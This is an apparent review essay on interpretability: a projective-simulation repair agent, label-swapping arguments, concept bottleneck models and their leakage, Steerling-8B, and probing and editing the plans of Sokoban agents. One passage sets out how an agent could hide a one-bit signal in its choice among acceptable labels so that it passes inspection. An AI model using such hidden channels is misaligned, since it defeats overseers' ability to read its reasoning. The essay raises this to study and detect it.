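They do expect the agent to have some ability to handle unfamiliar problems, because the checks on components and on causes reward a coherent explanation whatever the right diagnosis is. There are reasons to doubt that it will have much. A remedy that suits the hypothesis but isn't in the key gains at most 1.3 points for coherence and loses 10 for being wrong, so its weight falls while the weights of untried remedies stay at 1. In 16,766 steps, the agent can have tried at most 18 per cent of the 93,750 possible transitions from hypotheses to remedies. If unfamiliar symptoms lead it to a hypothesis that appears in no key, its choice of remedy may be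 close to a guess.

The displayed path would look the same as for a well-learned diagnosis, unless the program also shows how probable each transition was. This would be easy to test. Ten symptoms give 55 sets of one or two symptoms, and 44 scenarios can use at most 44 of these, leaving at least 11 for testing.

### Why the symptoms act only through the hypothesis

The repair agent's strongest claim to an honest explanation comes from its wiring. Call the symptoms s, the hypothesis m and the remedy a. After the first transition, the program discards every excitation outside m, so the second draw can use only transitions that start from clips in m. The weights of those transitions are the same whatever the symptoms were. The symptoms therefore don't enter into the second draw at all:

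p(a | m, s) = p(a | m)

Statisticians say in such a case that m "screens off" a from s. The agent's policy is then

P(a|s) = Σₘ p(m|s) × p(a|m)

Suppose that a slow machine with no internet leads the agent to hypothesize "malware in the operating system" 80 per cent of the time and "software damage in the operating system" 20 per cent of the time. The agent runs the antivirus after 95 per cent of its malware hypotheses and 10 per cent of its software-damage hypotheses, so with these symptoms it runs the antivirus with probability 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78. If someone replaces the hypothesis by hand, we can read the probability of running the antivirus directly from the weights. It is 95 per cent for "malware" and 10 per cent for "software damage", even if the symptoms were a blue screen and strange noises.

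The agent therefore does well on the questions of cause and completeness because of how it is designed. Of the four agents that would produce the same repair log, it must be the one in which the symptoms do not directly affect the choice of remedy.

The derivation assumes fixed weights, but during training a failed attempt changes the weights before the agent tries again with the same symptoms. The earlier failure therefore affects the next remedy without appearing in that remedy's path.

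The derivation also covers only the complete hypothesis, which includes the component as well as the cause. Knowing that "malware" was active doesn't tell us everything that influenced the remedy, because the agent's weights belong to combinations such as "operating system and malware". The cause may even make no difference in a particular case. If an agent always replaces the storage drive when it blames the drive, whether for physical damage or for a fault, it chooses the remedy based on the component. Explaining the replacement with "because it suspected physical damage" would then be misleading, even though the clip was active and nothing bypassed the middle layer.

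The third qualification concerns the variant of MEPS in which leftover excitations stay active. The symptoms still couldn't bypass the middle layer, but a leftover symptom could excite another cause later in the same deliberation. A snapshot of the first hypothesis would then be incomplete, so a reader would need the whole sequence.

To report the agent's steps, the program only has to save the transitions it drew. This record is needed because the agent may have used just one of two active symptoms. Showing only the last try would still hide the earlier failures. During training, the answer key determines when the agent stops. A working repair shop has no answer key, and a customer might like to know that the agent first proposed replacing the processor.

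### Swapping the labels

The wiring forces the agent to use its middle layer, but it doesn't ensure that the label "malware" in that layer corresponds to actual malware. To see why, suppose LeMaitre and colleagues had rewarded only the final remedy and left the agent to work out its own hypotheses.

We can swap "malware" and "physical damage" throughout the middle layer of an agent that repairs computers perfectly. Every transition that led to "malware" now leads to "physical damage" with the same weight, and vice versa. We also swap the transitions that leave these clips. A slow machine with no internet now leads to "physical damage" and then to the antivirus, while a dented one leads to "malware" and then to new parts.

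Write σ(m) for the hypothesis that has taken the place of m after the swap, and mark the new agent's probabilities with a prime. Then

P′(a|s) = Σₘ p′(σ(m)|s) × p′(a|σ(m)) = Σₘ p(m|s) × p(a|m) = P(a|s)

For any set of symptoms, the two agents have the same probability of choosing each remedy, so a reward that depends only on symptoms and remedies can't distinguish them. More training wouldn't help, because all the weights start out equal, and for every training run that ends with the sensible labels there is an equally likely run that ends with the swapped ones. Five causes can be arranged in 120 ways, so the chance of all five ending up with their proper names is at most 1 in 120.

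The numbers in the program are just as arbitrary. In an earlier version of the experiment, which had only eight symptoms, 20 meant "malware" and 22 meant "not connected". In the later version, 22 means "malware".

So something other than the final reward must tie the clips to their names. Suppose LeMaitre and colleagues had dropped the answer key for hypotheses and trained both transitions with the remaining checks.

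The check on components would partly determine what the component names in the middle layer mean. If someone swapped "motherboard" and "storage drive" in that layer, the agent would blame the drive, repair the motherboard, and lose 2 points instead of gaining 1. In the last layer, "motherboard" determines which part the shop works on, so the check connects the name in the middle layer to something outside the agent. But it connects the name only to the part the agent is about to repair, which may not be the part that caused the trouble.

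The check on fixes does something similar for causes. It would catch a swap of "malware" and "physical damage", because the agent would be replacing parts for malware alone. It would miss a swap of "physical damage" and "faulty" whenever the fix is to replace components, since both causes justify that fix. Under this check alone, "physical damage" would mean little more than "something that calls for new parts", so citing it would explain almost nothing about why the agent replaced them.

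Only the answer key for hypotheses distinguishes between causes that lead to the same repair. A hypothesis of "faulty" loses 10 points when the scenario lists "physical damage", even if the customer gets the same new motherboard either way.

### What a rewarded explanation leaves out

The agent thus names the cause its designers wanted it to name, but this isn't dishonest. A system rewarded for a separate explanation can learn to give a pleasing one while deciding on other grounds. Here the agent can reach a remedy only through the rewarded hypothesis, so it can't produce the hypothesis just for show. It also doesn't gain by using the hypothesis as a code for something else, as some neural networks with labelled layers do, because it loses points when the hypothesis departs from the key.

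The key can't supply evidence for a diagnosis. A human technician asked why they suspected malware rather than software damage might point to a scan result. The repair agent can point only to the symptoms and a large weight. The weight is large because the key listed malware for those symptoms, but the path doesn't record that history. If the scenario's author had mistakenly listed malware when the real cause was a loose cable, training would have taught the agent to answer "malware" just as reliably and would have penalized it for naming the cable. A high hypothesis reward therefore shows that the agent has learned what the key taught it, whether or not the key was correct.

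The "malware" clip represents something, because it carries information about the cause listed in the key, the agent uses it to choose a remedy, and it can be wrong, as it often is early in training. But the simulated shop contains no malware apart from the word in the key. The agent never runs a scan or sees a machine recover, and the symptoms stay fixed for the whole episode. "The cause my trainers listed for these symptoms" would therefore describe the clip more exactly than "malware" does.

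LeMaitre and colleagues would reply that the agent was built to be inspected, and they have a good case. Its thoughts are visible as combinations of separate concepts. Designers can build knowledge of a field into the network's structure, as they did by arranging symptoms, hypotheses and remedies in layers. A person can also add or remove excitations by hand and watch how the deliberation changes, so anyone who doubts an explanation can test it.

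Such tests need care. If the active hypothesis is "operating system, malware" and someone removes "malware", the agent has only a component and no cause. None of its transitions start from a component alone, so it can't choose a remedy. This shows that the agent needs some cause, but not whether malware mattered more than another cause would have.

Removing one of two causes can mislead in a different way. In the scenario of the dropped computer, removing "software damage" leaves the motherboard, the drive and "physical damage". This is still a sensible hypothesis, and replacing the parts would still be the right response. But if the agent learned its remedy from the full hypothesis, it may have no trained weights for the reduced one and may pick almost any repair. An observer who saw "replace components" disappear might then wrongly conclude that the agent had replaced the parts because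 of the software damage.

Replacing the whole hypothesis with one from another scenario the agent has mastered is safer. The agent should then choose the other scenario's remedy. To test whether the cause matters apart from the component, one would look for two mastered hypotheses with the same components but different causes.

### Clips that gain meaning from prediction

An agent can also develop meaningful intermediate clips without an answer key. In *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*, Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2025) built a PS agent that learns by predicting what it will sense next. The name refers to the free energy principle, a theory that describes living things and other adaptive systems as keeping sensory surprise low.

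The agent has several intermediate clips for each observation, called clone clips. Every clone of "light on" predicts that the agent will see the light on, and training doesn't change this. Training changes only the transitions between clones, of which there is one set for each action. When the agent acts, it draws a transition to another clone and so predicts the next observation. It continues until a prediction fails, and then updates each transition:

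new h = h − γ(h − h₀) + f·R

f counts the correct predictions from that transition to the end of the run. If three predictions succeed and the fourth fails, the first transition has f = 3, the second has 2, the third has 1 and the fourth has 0. A transition gains the most when it starts a long run of correct predictions, so the agent learns to distinguish situations that look the same now but develop differently.

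In one test, an animal gets food by waiting one step after a light comes on and then pressing a lever. If it presses too early, it has to start again. The observation "light on, hungry" is the same before and after the wait, so an agent that relied on the observation alone couldn't determine when to press. Pazem and colleagues gave each observation two clones and trained 100 agents for 4,000 episodes. In a successful agent, one clone of "light on, hungry" becomes active when the light has just come on, and the agent can reach the other only by waiting. The second clone can fairly be read as "the light is on and the agent has already waited", although nobody rewarded the agent for giving it that meaning.

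The relabelling argument still applies, because the two clones could swap roles without affecting any prediction. Each agent has to settle on one assignment of roles, which Pazem and colleagues call a convention. The agents' predictions plateau until they do, and some of the agents trained directly on the task never got past this stage. Learning to predict thus gives clips roles, but people have to find out which clip has which role in each trained agent. Some clips may also be spare. In one agent, both clones of "light off, hungry" stood for the same situation, and one clone of "light off, satiated" was never used.

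A second test shows how people can work out the roles. An agent searches for food on a three-by-three grid and senses only the strength of the smell, from 0 to 3. Three cells near the lower left corner have strength 0. In one trained agent, moving left or down from one of the strength-0 clones leads back to that clone, as it would in a corner with walls on two sides. Moving right or up leads to the other two clones, which must then represent the neighbouring cells. Pazem and colleagues could match every clone to exactly one cell in this way. The label "lower left corner" came after training, and anyone can check it against the agent's predictions.

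An agent that has just arrived in the grid doesn't know which of several similar cells it is in, so in one version it excites all the clone clips that fit the current smell and drops those whose predictions fail. This roughly doubled the length of its correct runs. But a reader who knew only the repair agent would misread a display of these clips, because several active clips now mean that one of them is true, while in the repair agent they mean that all of them are in use.

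The uncertainty also affects what the agent does. Each active clone contributes a possible action, and the agent draws its move from these. Pazem and colleagues found that agents starting directly below the food took an average of 1.5 steps to reach it when one step was enough. They suggest that the agent was wrong about its position half the time. An honest explanation of such a detour would have to mention the possibility that the agent rejected.

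The active clone doesn't determine the action by itself either, because the action also depends on a goal, which people set by choosing a preferred observation. When Pazem and colleagues changed the goal from the strongest smell to the weakest, the agents worked out new routes without more experience of the grid. The same belief about the same cell then led to a different move. So "because it was in the middle cell" doesn't fully explain why the agent went up. In the repair agent, the hypothesis is enough because training has built the goal into the weights.

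Prediction can also require many transitions, because their number grows with the square of the number of clones. The grid needs only 4 × 12² = 576, but a repair shop would need many more. Pazem and colleagues report that the agent can fail even in a small environment if many situations in it look alike.

Still, the approach suggests what the repair agent lacks, which is a way to run the antivirus and then observe whether the machine recovers. With that ability, it could learn to distinguish slow machines that recover from those that don't. If a clip became active only for the machines that recover, there would be some justification for calling it "malware" without relying on an answer key. That justification would still be limited by what the agent can observe. If two causes produced the same symptoms and responded in the same way to every fix, the agent would not need to tell them apart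 to predict what it observes.

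## Neural networks with a layer of named concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that must pass every decision through a layer of named concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it first scores properties such as "wing is black" and "beak is hooked", then predicts the species from those scores alone. People supply the names through labelled examples, much as the repair agent's trainers did through their answer key. Unlike the repair agent's clips, which are either active or inactive, the scores in this layer are graded and can encode information beyond the named concepts.

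### Training and correcting the model

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its name, though similar programs for recognising faces and animals date from 2009. Write x for the input, c for its true concepts and y for the right answer. One part of the network, g, turns x into concept scores, and another part, f, turns the scores into a decision, so the whole model computes f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train it:

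- In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from the scores that g produces.
- In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising a single loss:

loss = Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

L_Y measures the error in the decision for example i, L_C measures the error in its concept j, and λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. At λ = 0, the concept names have no effect on training and the model is an ordinary network.

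Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays and 11,788 bird photographs. The x-ray model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joints, and used them to grade arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird model used 112 yes-or-no attributes to choose among 200 species. The ordinary network in the table has no concept layer, so its attribute errors come from a probe fitted afterwards.

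| Model | Error in arthritis grade (root mean square) | Wrong species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept layer cost nothing on the x-rays and between 2 and 7 percentage points on the birds.

In return, a person can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can overwrite its score, rerun f and read the new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird model needed corrections to several groups of attributes before it improved much. Even that result is optimistic, because the experimenters had given every bird of a species the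 same attributes.

One x-ray model did slightly worse when it was given the true concepts in place of its own scores. Koh and colleagues had trained it jointly with λ = 0.01, so it had learned mostly to predict the grade and only incidentally to predict the concepts. Its last layers evidently relied on information in the scores that the true concepts did not contain.

### How 0.6 and 0.9 can both mean "black"

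Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens in 200 photographs, 100 of each, and its only named concept is "wing is black". Both birds have black wings, so the concept is useless for the task. Joint training could nevertheless produce a network that scores 0.9 for every crow and 0.6 for every raven. Anyone who reads scores above 0.5 as "yes" will see "wing is black" 200 times and will find no mistakes. Let the last layer compute

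P(crow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(s − 0.75)))

where s is the score. For s = 0.9 this gives 95 per cent, and for s = 0.6 it gives 5 per cent.

| What the last layer receives | Crow photographs | Raven photographs | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own scores | 0.9, so 95% crow | 0.6, so 5% crow | 200 of 200 |
| Every score corrected to 1 | 1, so 99% crow | 1, so 99% crow | 100 of 200 |

The displayed explanations are "wing is black, so crow" and "wing is black, so raven". They cannot both be right about what decided the answer. A birdwatcher who sees 0.6 for a plainly black wing and corrects it to 1 will make a correct answer wrong.

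Joint training favours this arrangement. A common loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The leaky network has an average concept loss of 0.31 and a decision loss of 0.05. A clean network that scores 0.99 for every wing has a concept loss of 0.01, but it must guess the species, so its decision loss is 0.69. The leaky network has the lower total loss whenever λ is below about 2.2. Raising λ further doesn't solve the problem, because a network with scores of 0.99 and 0.95 and a steeper last layer separates the species just as well and has a lower total loss than the clean network until λ reaches about 31.

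Researchers call this leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses it to recognise men. Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't make the model's answers worse.

### The demonstrations of 2021

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) retrained the x-ray model with one concept at a time and compared it with a predictor that received only the true value of that concept. For the tenth concept, this predictor had an error of 0.80. The independent model had an error of 0.79 and the sequential model 0.75, but the joint model had only 0.44, close to the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. In the joint model, a single score that was supposed to describe one feature of the knee contained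 most of the information the model could extract from the x-ray. The paper concluded that independent training might be the only method that works as intended.

Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even in the independent model. This is weaker evidence, because they suspect that such maps may be unsuitable for concept layers.

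Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that joint training is not the only cause. Their model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true concept labels were always "no" and a model using them could only guess. They trained the concept part first, without reference to odd and even, yet the complete model still classified 69 per cent of the digits correctly. The score for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits. That distance varies with the shape of the digit, so the last layers could use it to recognise other digits.

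A second test left out a concept that the task needed. The answer depended on three independent yes-or-no facts and was "yes" if at least two were true, but the model had named concepts for only two of the facts. Those two settle the answer when they agree and leave it to a guess when they disagree, so they allow at most 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent. Mahinpei and colleagues found traces of the missing fact in both named scores. They then added an unnamed slot for it, but the network did not reliably store the fact there, and the named scores stayed impure.

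### Putting a number on leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a score reveals about the answer with what the true concept reveals. Their concepts-task leakage for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the score, H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the crow and raven example, CTL is 1, its maximum, because the score fully determines the species while the true concept gives no information about it. A related measure, interconcept leakage, similarly measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

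A model can have leakage even when its accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every answer right. When the researchers replaced the scores with the true concepts, the first model's accuracy stayed the same, while the second's fell by 67 percentage points. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this kind of drop ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. In models with graded scores, raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

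Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and making the last layer too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. The second result is a problem because designers often choose a simple last layer so that people can read its weights. If the task is complicated, the concept scores may encode the complexity that the last layer can't, and the weights then apply to scores that no longer mean what their names suggest.

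A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to reach its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.108 for a probabilistic version, and only 0.002 for ECBM. ECBM leaks so little because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept labels may be accurate, but they would fail a test of whether they cause the answer.

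### Would on-or-off concepts be enough?

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would stop the crow and raven trick. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, while a score with ten distinguishable levels can carry about 3.3 bits. Parisini and colleagues measured near-zero leakage in independently trained models with rounded ("hard") concepts.

Many on-or-off concepts can still carry a lot of information together. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and used the side on which each image fell as a meaningless concept. With one such label, a network told odd from even 56 per cent of the time, and with 100 it reached 78 per cent. Graded versions gave 59 and 92 per cent. The on-or-off labels were all accurate, so they carried no hidden information, but a network could use the whole set as a fingerprint of the image. A long list of correct bird attributes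 might work in the same way.

The choice among several acceptable labels can also carry a hidden signal. For example, if a repair agent's trainers accepted either "physical damage" or "faulty part" for any broken drive, the agent could learn to choose "faulty part" whenever the machine also needs an antivirus run, and its last layer could learn to respond to that choice. Every excitation would be fully on or off, and every label would pass inspection. A choice between two acceptable labels can carry one bit, and a choice among four can carry two. The real agent's answer key prevents this by specifying the causes in each scenario. In other systems, one could test for a hidden signal by swapping one acceptable label for another and checking whether the decision changes when it shouldn't.

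### The price of each remedy

Using hard concepts can reduce a network's accuracy. In experiments by Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, a network without a concept requirement identified 91.9 per cent of the birds, compared with 70.8 per cent for a jointly trained model with graded scores and 65.0 per cent for one with hard concepts. On a set of animal photographs, the figures were 89.3, 87.6 and 85.3 per cent, so the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task and its concepts.

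Another approach is to keep the graded scores but penalise any information in them beyond the concept itself. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that the usual training requires the concept to be predictable from the score, but not the score from the concept. Scores of 0.6 and 0.9 for equally black wings meet the first requirement but fail the second, so the paper proposes training for both. Galliamov and colleagues penalise the information that the concept layer keeps about the image. This raised the graded bird model to 72.7 per cent and an independently trained hard model from 64.4 to 69.1, though several of the animal models lost up to about a point. In models that combine text and images, *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) halved the concept error and cut task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145, a useful reduction that still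 left most of the leakage in place.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to them will be inaccurate. With only 22 bird concepts, an independent model identified 47.6 per cent of species, while a hybrid with 500 additional unnamed elements identified 73.3 per cent. Such elements form a side channel, a route by which information reaches the decision without passing through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel makes it hard to correct one concept cleanly, because the channel may carry that concept too. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss that measures the error in the decision when every named concept is set to its true value. With this loss, the hybrid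 responded well to corrections. Its five heaviest weights for each species included, on average, 4.3 of the five concepts that the independent model weighted most, compared with about 4.5 for two independent models trained from different random starts.

This is a good defence of the hybrid as a tool that people can correct, but a less convincing defence of its explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga says that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. But a hard model's concepts do fully determine its decision, even if they don't determine the bird's actual species. The hybrid gains about 26 points of accuracy, and much of that presumably comes from unnamed elements, so listing its named concepts leaves out part of the reason for its decisions.

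People rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some of them can make decisions worse. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 helped slightly on average, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the average loss was at some stage higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that makes the decision worse reduced this share to 51.4 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent. The harms were small, with the loss at the worst stage rising by an average of 0.0054 without the new penalty and 0.0004 with it. However, Verghese and colleagues also prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large in specially constructed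 cases, even when Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for harmless leakage hold almost exactly.

A longer list of concepts would address incompleteness directly. People used to have to label every example, but as *CHOQOLATE* (2026) recounts, models trained on images and text together can now score concepts without such labels. Parisini and colleagues expect these models to leak as sequential ones do, and the leakage is difficult to measure without true labels. A long list also gives people more to check. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method for choosing which concepts to correct. It halves the error after 12 corrections on average, compared with 43 when concepts are corrected in random order, but few people would make even 12 corrections for one photograph.

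### Concept layers in language models and acting agents

Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has the largest list of named concepts so far. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built it at the company Guide Labs and describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They used an automatic annotator to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts. A concept layer sits between the main network and the final step that chooses the words. It contains the named concepts, unnamed ones, and a residual for whatever is left over. The model's score for each possible word is a sum over these parts, so one can calculate exactly how much a concept contributed, and strengthen or suppress it.

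Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller training runs, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with scale, and larger models sent more of each prediction through concepts and less through the residual. These results are strong evidence that concept layers are practical in language models. But even when the sum is exact, the meaning of its terms remains uncertain, and a graded concept can leak here as it can in a bird classifier. The layer also comes at the end of the computation, so it shows which concepts supported a word but not the steps that led to those concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept layers at several depths of a text model, which is closer to a chain of steps, but the network learns those concepts itself, so they have no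 names.

In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) count a concept as relevant to an agent's decisions if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions. Their algorithm selects concepts by this rule, and the resulting agents respond better to corrections.

*Prism* (2026) ran a causal test on an agent that plays the board game Go and assigns one of its learned concepts to each position. The agent normally won every game against the program GnuGo. When the experimenters replaced its moves with random legal ones wherever a concept called C16 was active, in 15.4 per cent of positions, its win rate fell to 51.8 per cent. Those positions clearly matter, but random moves in critical positions would do damage whatever C16 stood for, so the result is weak evidence of what C16 means.

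*Escaping Local Views* (2026) instead forced individual concepts on or off in a team of agents fighting simulated battles. The team normally won all its games, but it won none of ten with concept C11 forced off and six of ten with C11 forced on. The agents apparently need C11's activation to vary with the situation, as one would expect if they use the concept. The evidence about meaning is for a different concept, C2, whose activation fell as a particular enemy moved away and dropped sharply when that enemy died. An explanation such as "it attacked because the enemy was near" would need both kinds of evidence for the same concept.

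## Game-playing networks whose plans can be read from hidden layers

When a network is trained only to win a game, its hidden layers can take any form that helps it choose good moves, so their elements have no labels. Researchers have still found plans inside two such networks, one for a box-pushing puzzle and one for chess. They guessed which concepts a planner would need, searched the activations for them, and then altered the activations to see whether the moves changed.

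### The Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled board and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent built on the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and loses 0.01 per step. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no simulator of the game and no search procedure. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3 per cent of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

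The agent has three layers. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. Before each move, the agent runs through all three layers three times, making nine layer updates. Each run is called a tick, and the top layer's output feeds into the bottom layer at the next tick. The layers keep their numbers from one move to the next, so a plan can continue to develop over many moves.

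### Reading the plan square by square

For each square, Bush and colleagues looked for the direction of the agent's next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also have the value "never". The true values depend on what the agent does in the rest of the game, so a layer that contains them early on contains a prediction.

The probes were very simple. Each one takes the 32 numbers at a square, written g, and calculates a score for each of the five possible answers:

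score of answer k = w_k · g

Here w_k is a list of 32 weights learned from 3,000 games, and the probe picks the answer with the highest score. For box pushes, "never" is right for roughly nine squares in ten, so a probe could be highly accurate by always answering "never", without detecting any plan. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect probe. The table gives the average F1 over the five answers, with each answer counted equally.

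| What the probe reads | Agent's next step onto the square | Next box push off the square |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| The board itself, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| The board itself, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The last two rows are controls. Probes this simple can't predict the plan from the positions of the walls and boxes, even when they're also given the neighbouring squares. If they could, a probe's success on the hidden layers would be little evidence about the network.

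Bush and colleagues also tested whether the agent stores its plan as a list of coming moves, such as "left, left, up". Probes applied to a whole layer predicted the next ten moves only slightly better than probes applied to the board. The plan is therefore more like a set of directions tied to places on the board than a list of moves.

The maps contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route, which the agent usually corrects later. These mistakes aren't evidence that the labels misdescribe what the layers mean, just as a wrong diagnosis isn't in the repair agent. But a probe can't show whether an arrow belongs to a part of the network that chooses where the box will go or to a part that only predicts it.

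### How the plan grows

From tick to tick, the maps show routes growing forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, until they meet. Some routes later disappear. In one level, the first map shows a box's route going down a short corridor. That push would have cut the agent off from another box, and a few ticks later the map shows a longer route that leaves the corridor open.

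If the agent is searching in this way, extra time should help it. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of a game, which gave it 15 ticks to compute, and its plans became more accurate. They also built levels in which the obvious first push puts a box on a target but blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor without extra time, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor, as one would expect if it had to build its plan backward from the far end.

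Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found weights that produce this growth in another DRC agent with the same layers and ticks. They didn't need probes. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, a sheet of numbers that covers the whole board, and the three layers have 96 channels in all. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every one and found 20 that track box pushes in a particular direction and 10 that track the agent's own steps. A high number in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. The plan develops as follows:

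1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other weights, the plan extension kernels, copy a high number to the next square in the same direction. Weaker ones turn the route around a corner.
3. Where a route hits a wall, the network produces a negative number. The same kernels spread it back along the route, which fades and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two directions compete for a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

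Taufeeque and colleagues tested the third step by making the negative numbers at walls positive. In one level, the plan then ran through a wall. Across 512 levels, in channels for distant moves, the change stopped the neighbouring piece of route from fading in 85 per cent of cases. It did so in only 49 per cent of cases in channels for roughly the next ten moves. The researchers suggest that negative numbers in these channels also have other functions, such as settling the competition between directions. Four other separately trained agents developed similar channels and kernels.

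The agent usually takes the shortest route because this mechanism connects a box to a target sooner when the route is short. The channels don't measure length, so it would be wrong to say that the agent chose a route because it was short. When Taufeeque and colleagues started the agent with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion, it took the longer one.

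### From a readable plan to a used one

A probe can read a plan perfectly from numbers that have no effect on the agent's moves. Suppose two numbers at a square, u and v, are both 1 when the agent will push a box to the right and 0 otherwise. The later layers use only u, and the agent pushes right whenever u is above 0.6. A probe that reads only v would predict every push to the right, even though changing v wouldn't affect the agent's moves.

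A probe that reads both numbers might give each a weight of 0.5, and it would also be perfectly accurate. But if we tried to cause a push by adding these weights to the two numbers, u would rise only from 0 to 0.5 and the agent would not push. So an edit can fail because the probe has mixed the number that affects the agent's decision with one that is only correlated with it.

Bush and colleagues made this kind of edit. To put an arrow on a square, they added the probe's weights for that answer to the numbers there:

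new g = g + w_k

The experimenters built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. The experimenters then added "never" to the squares of the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added the weights of untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

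| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Same, random weights | Box takes long route | Same, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success rate varied widely between sets of random weights. Almost any strong disturbance on the short route can probably make the agent leave it sometimes. The best evidence for the box plan therefore comes from layer 3, where the random edits almost never worked. The evidence from layer 1 is much less convincing.

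A disturbance is also unlikely to explain a second result. Bush and colleagues made 200 levels like the corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra time for planning. Adding an arrow that led the agent into the corridor, or one that pushed the blocking box aside, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed, much as extra planning time did.

These experiments are stronger evidence than any probe score could be that the representations in the hidden layers cause the agent's actions. They also support the labels, since the agent acted as if the added arrows were part of its plan.

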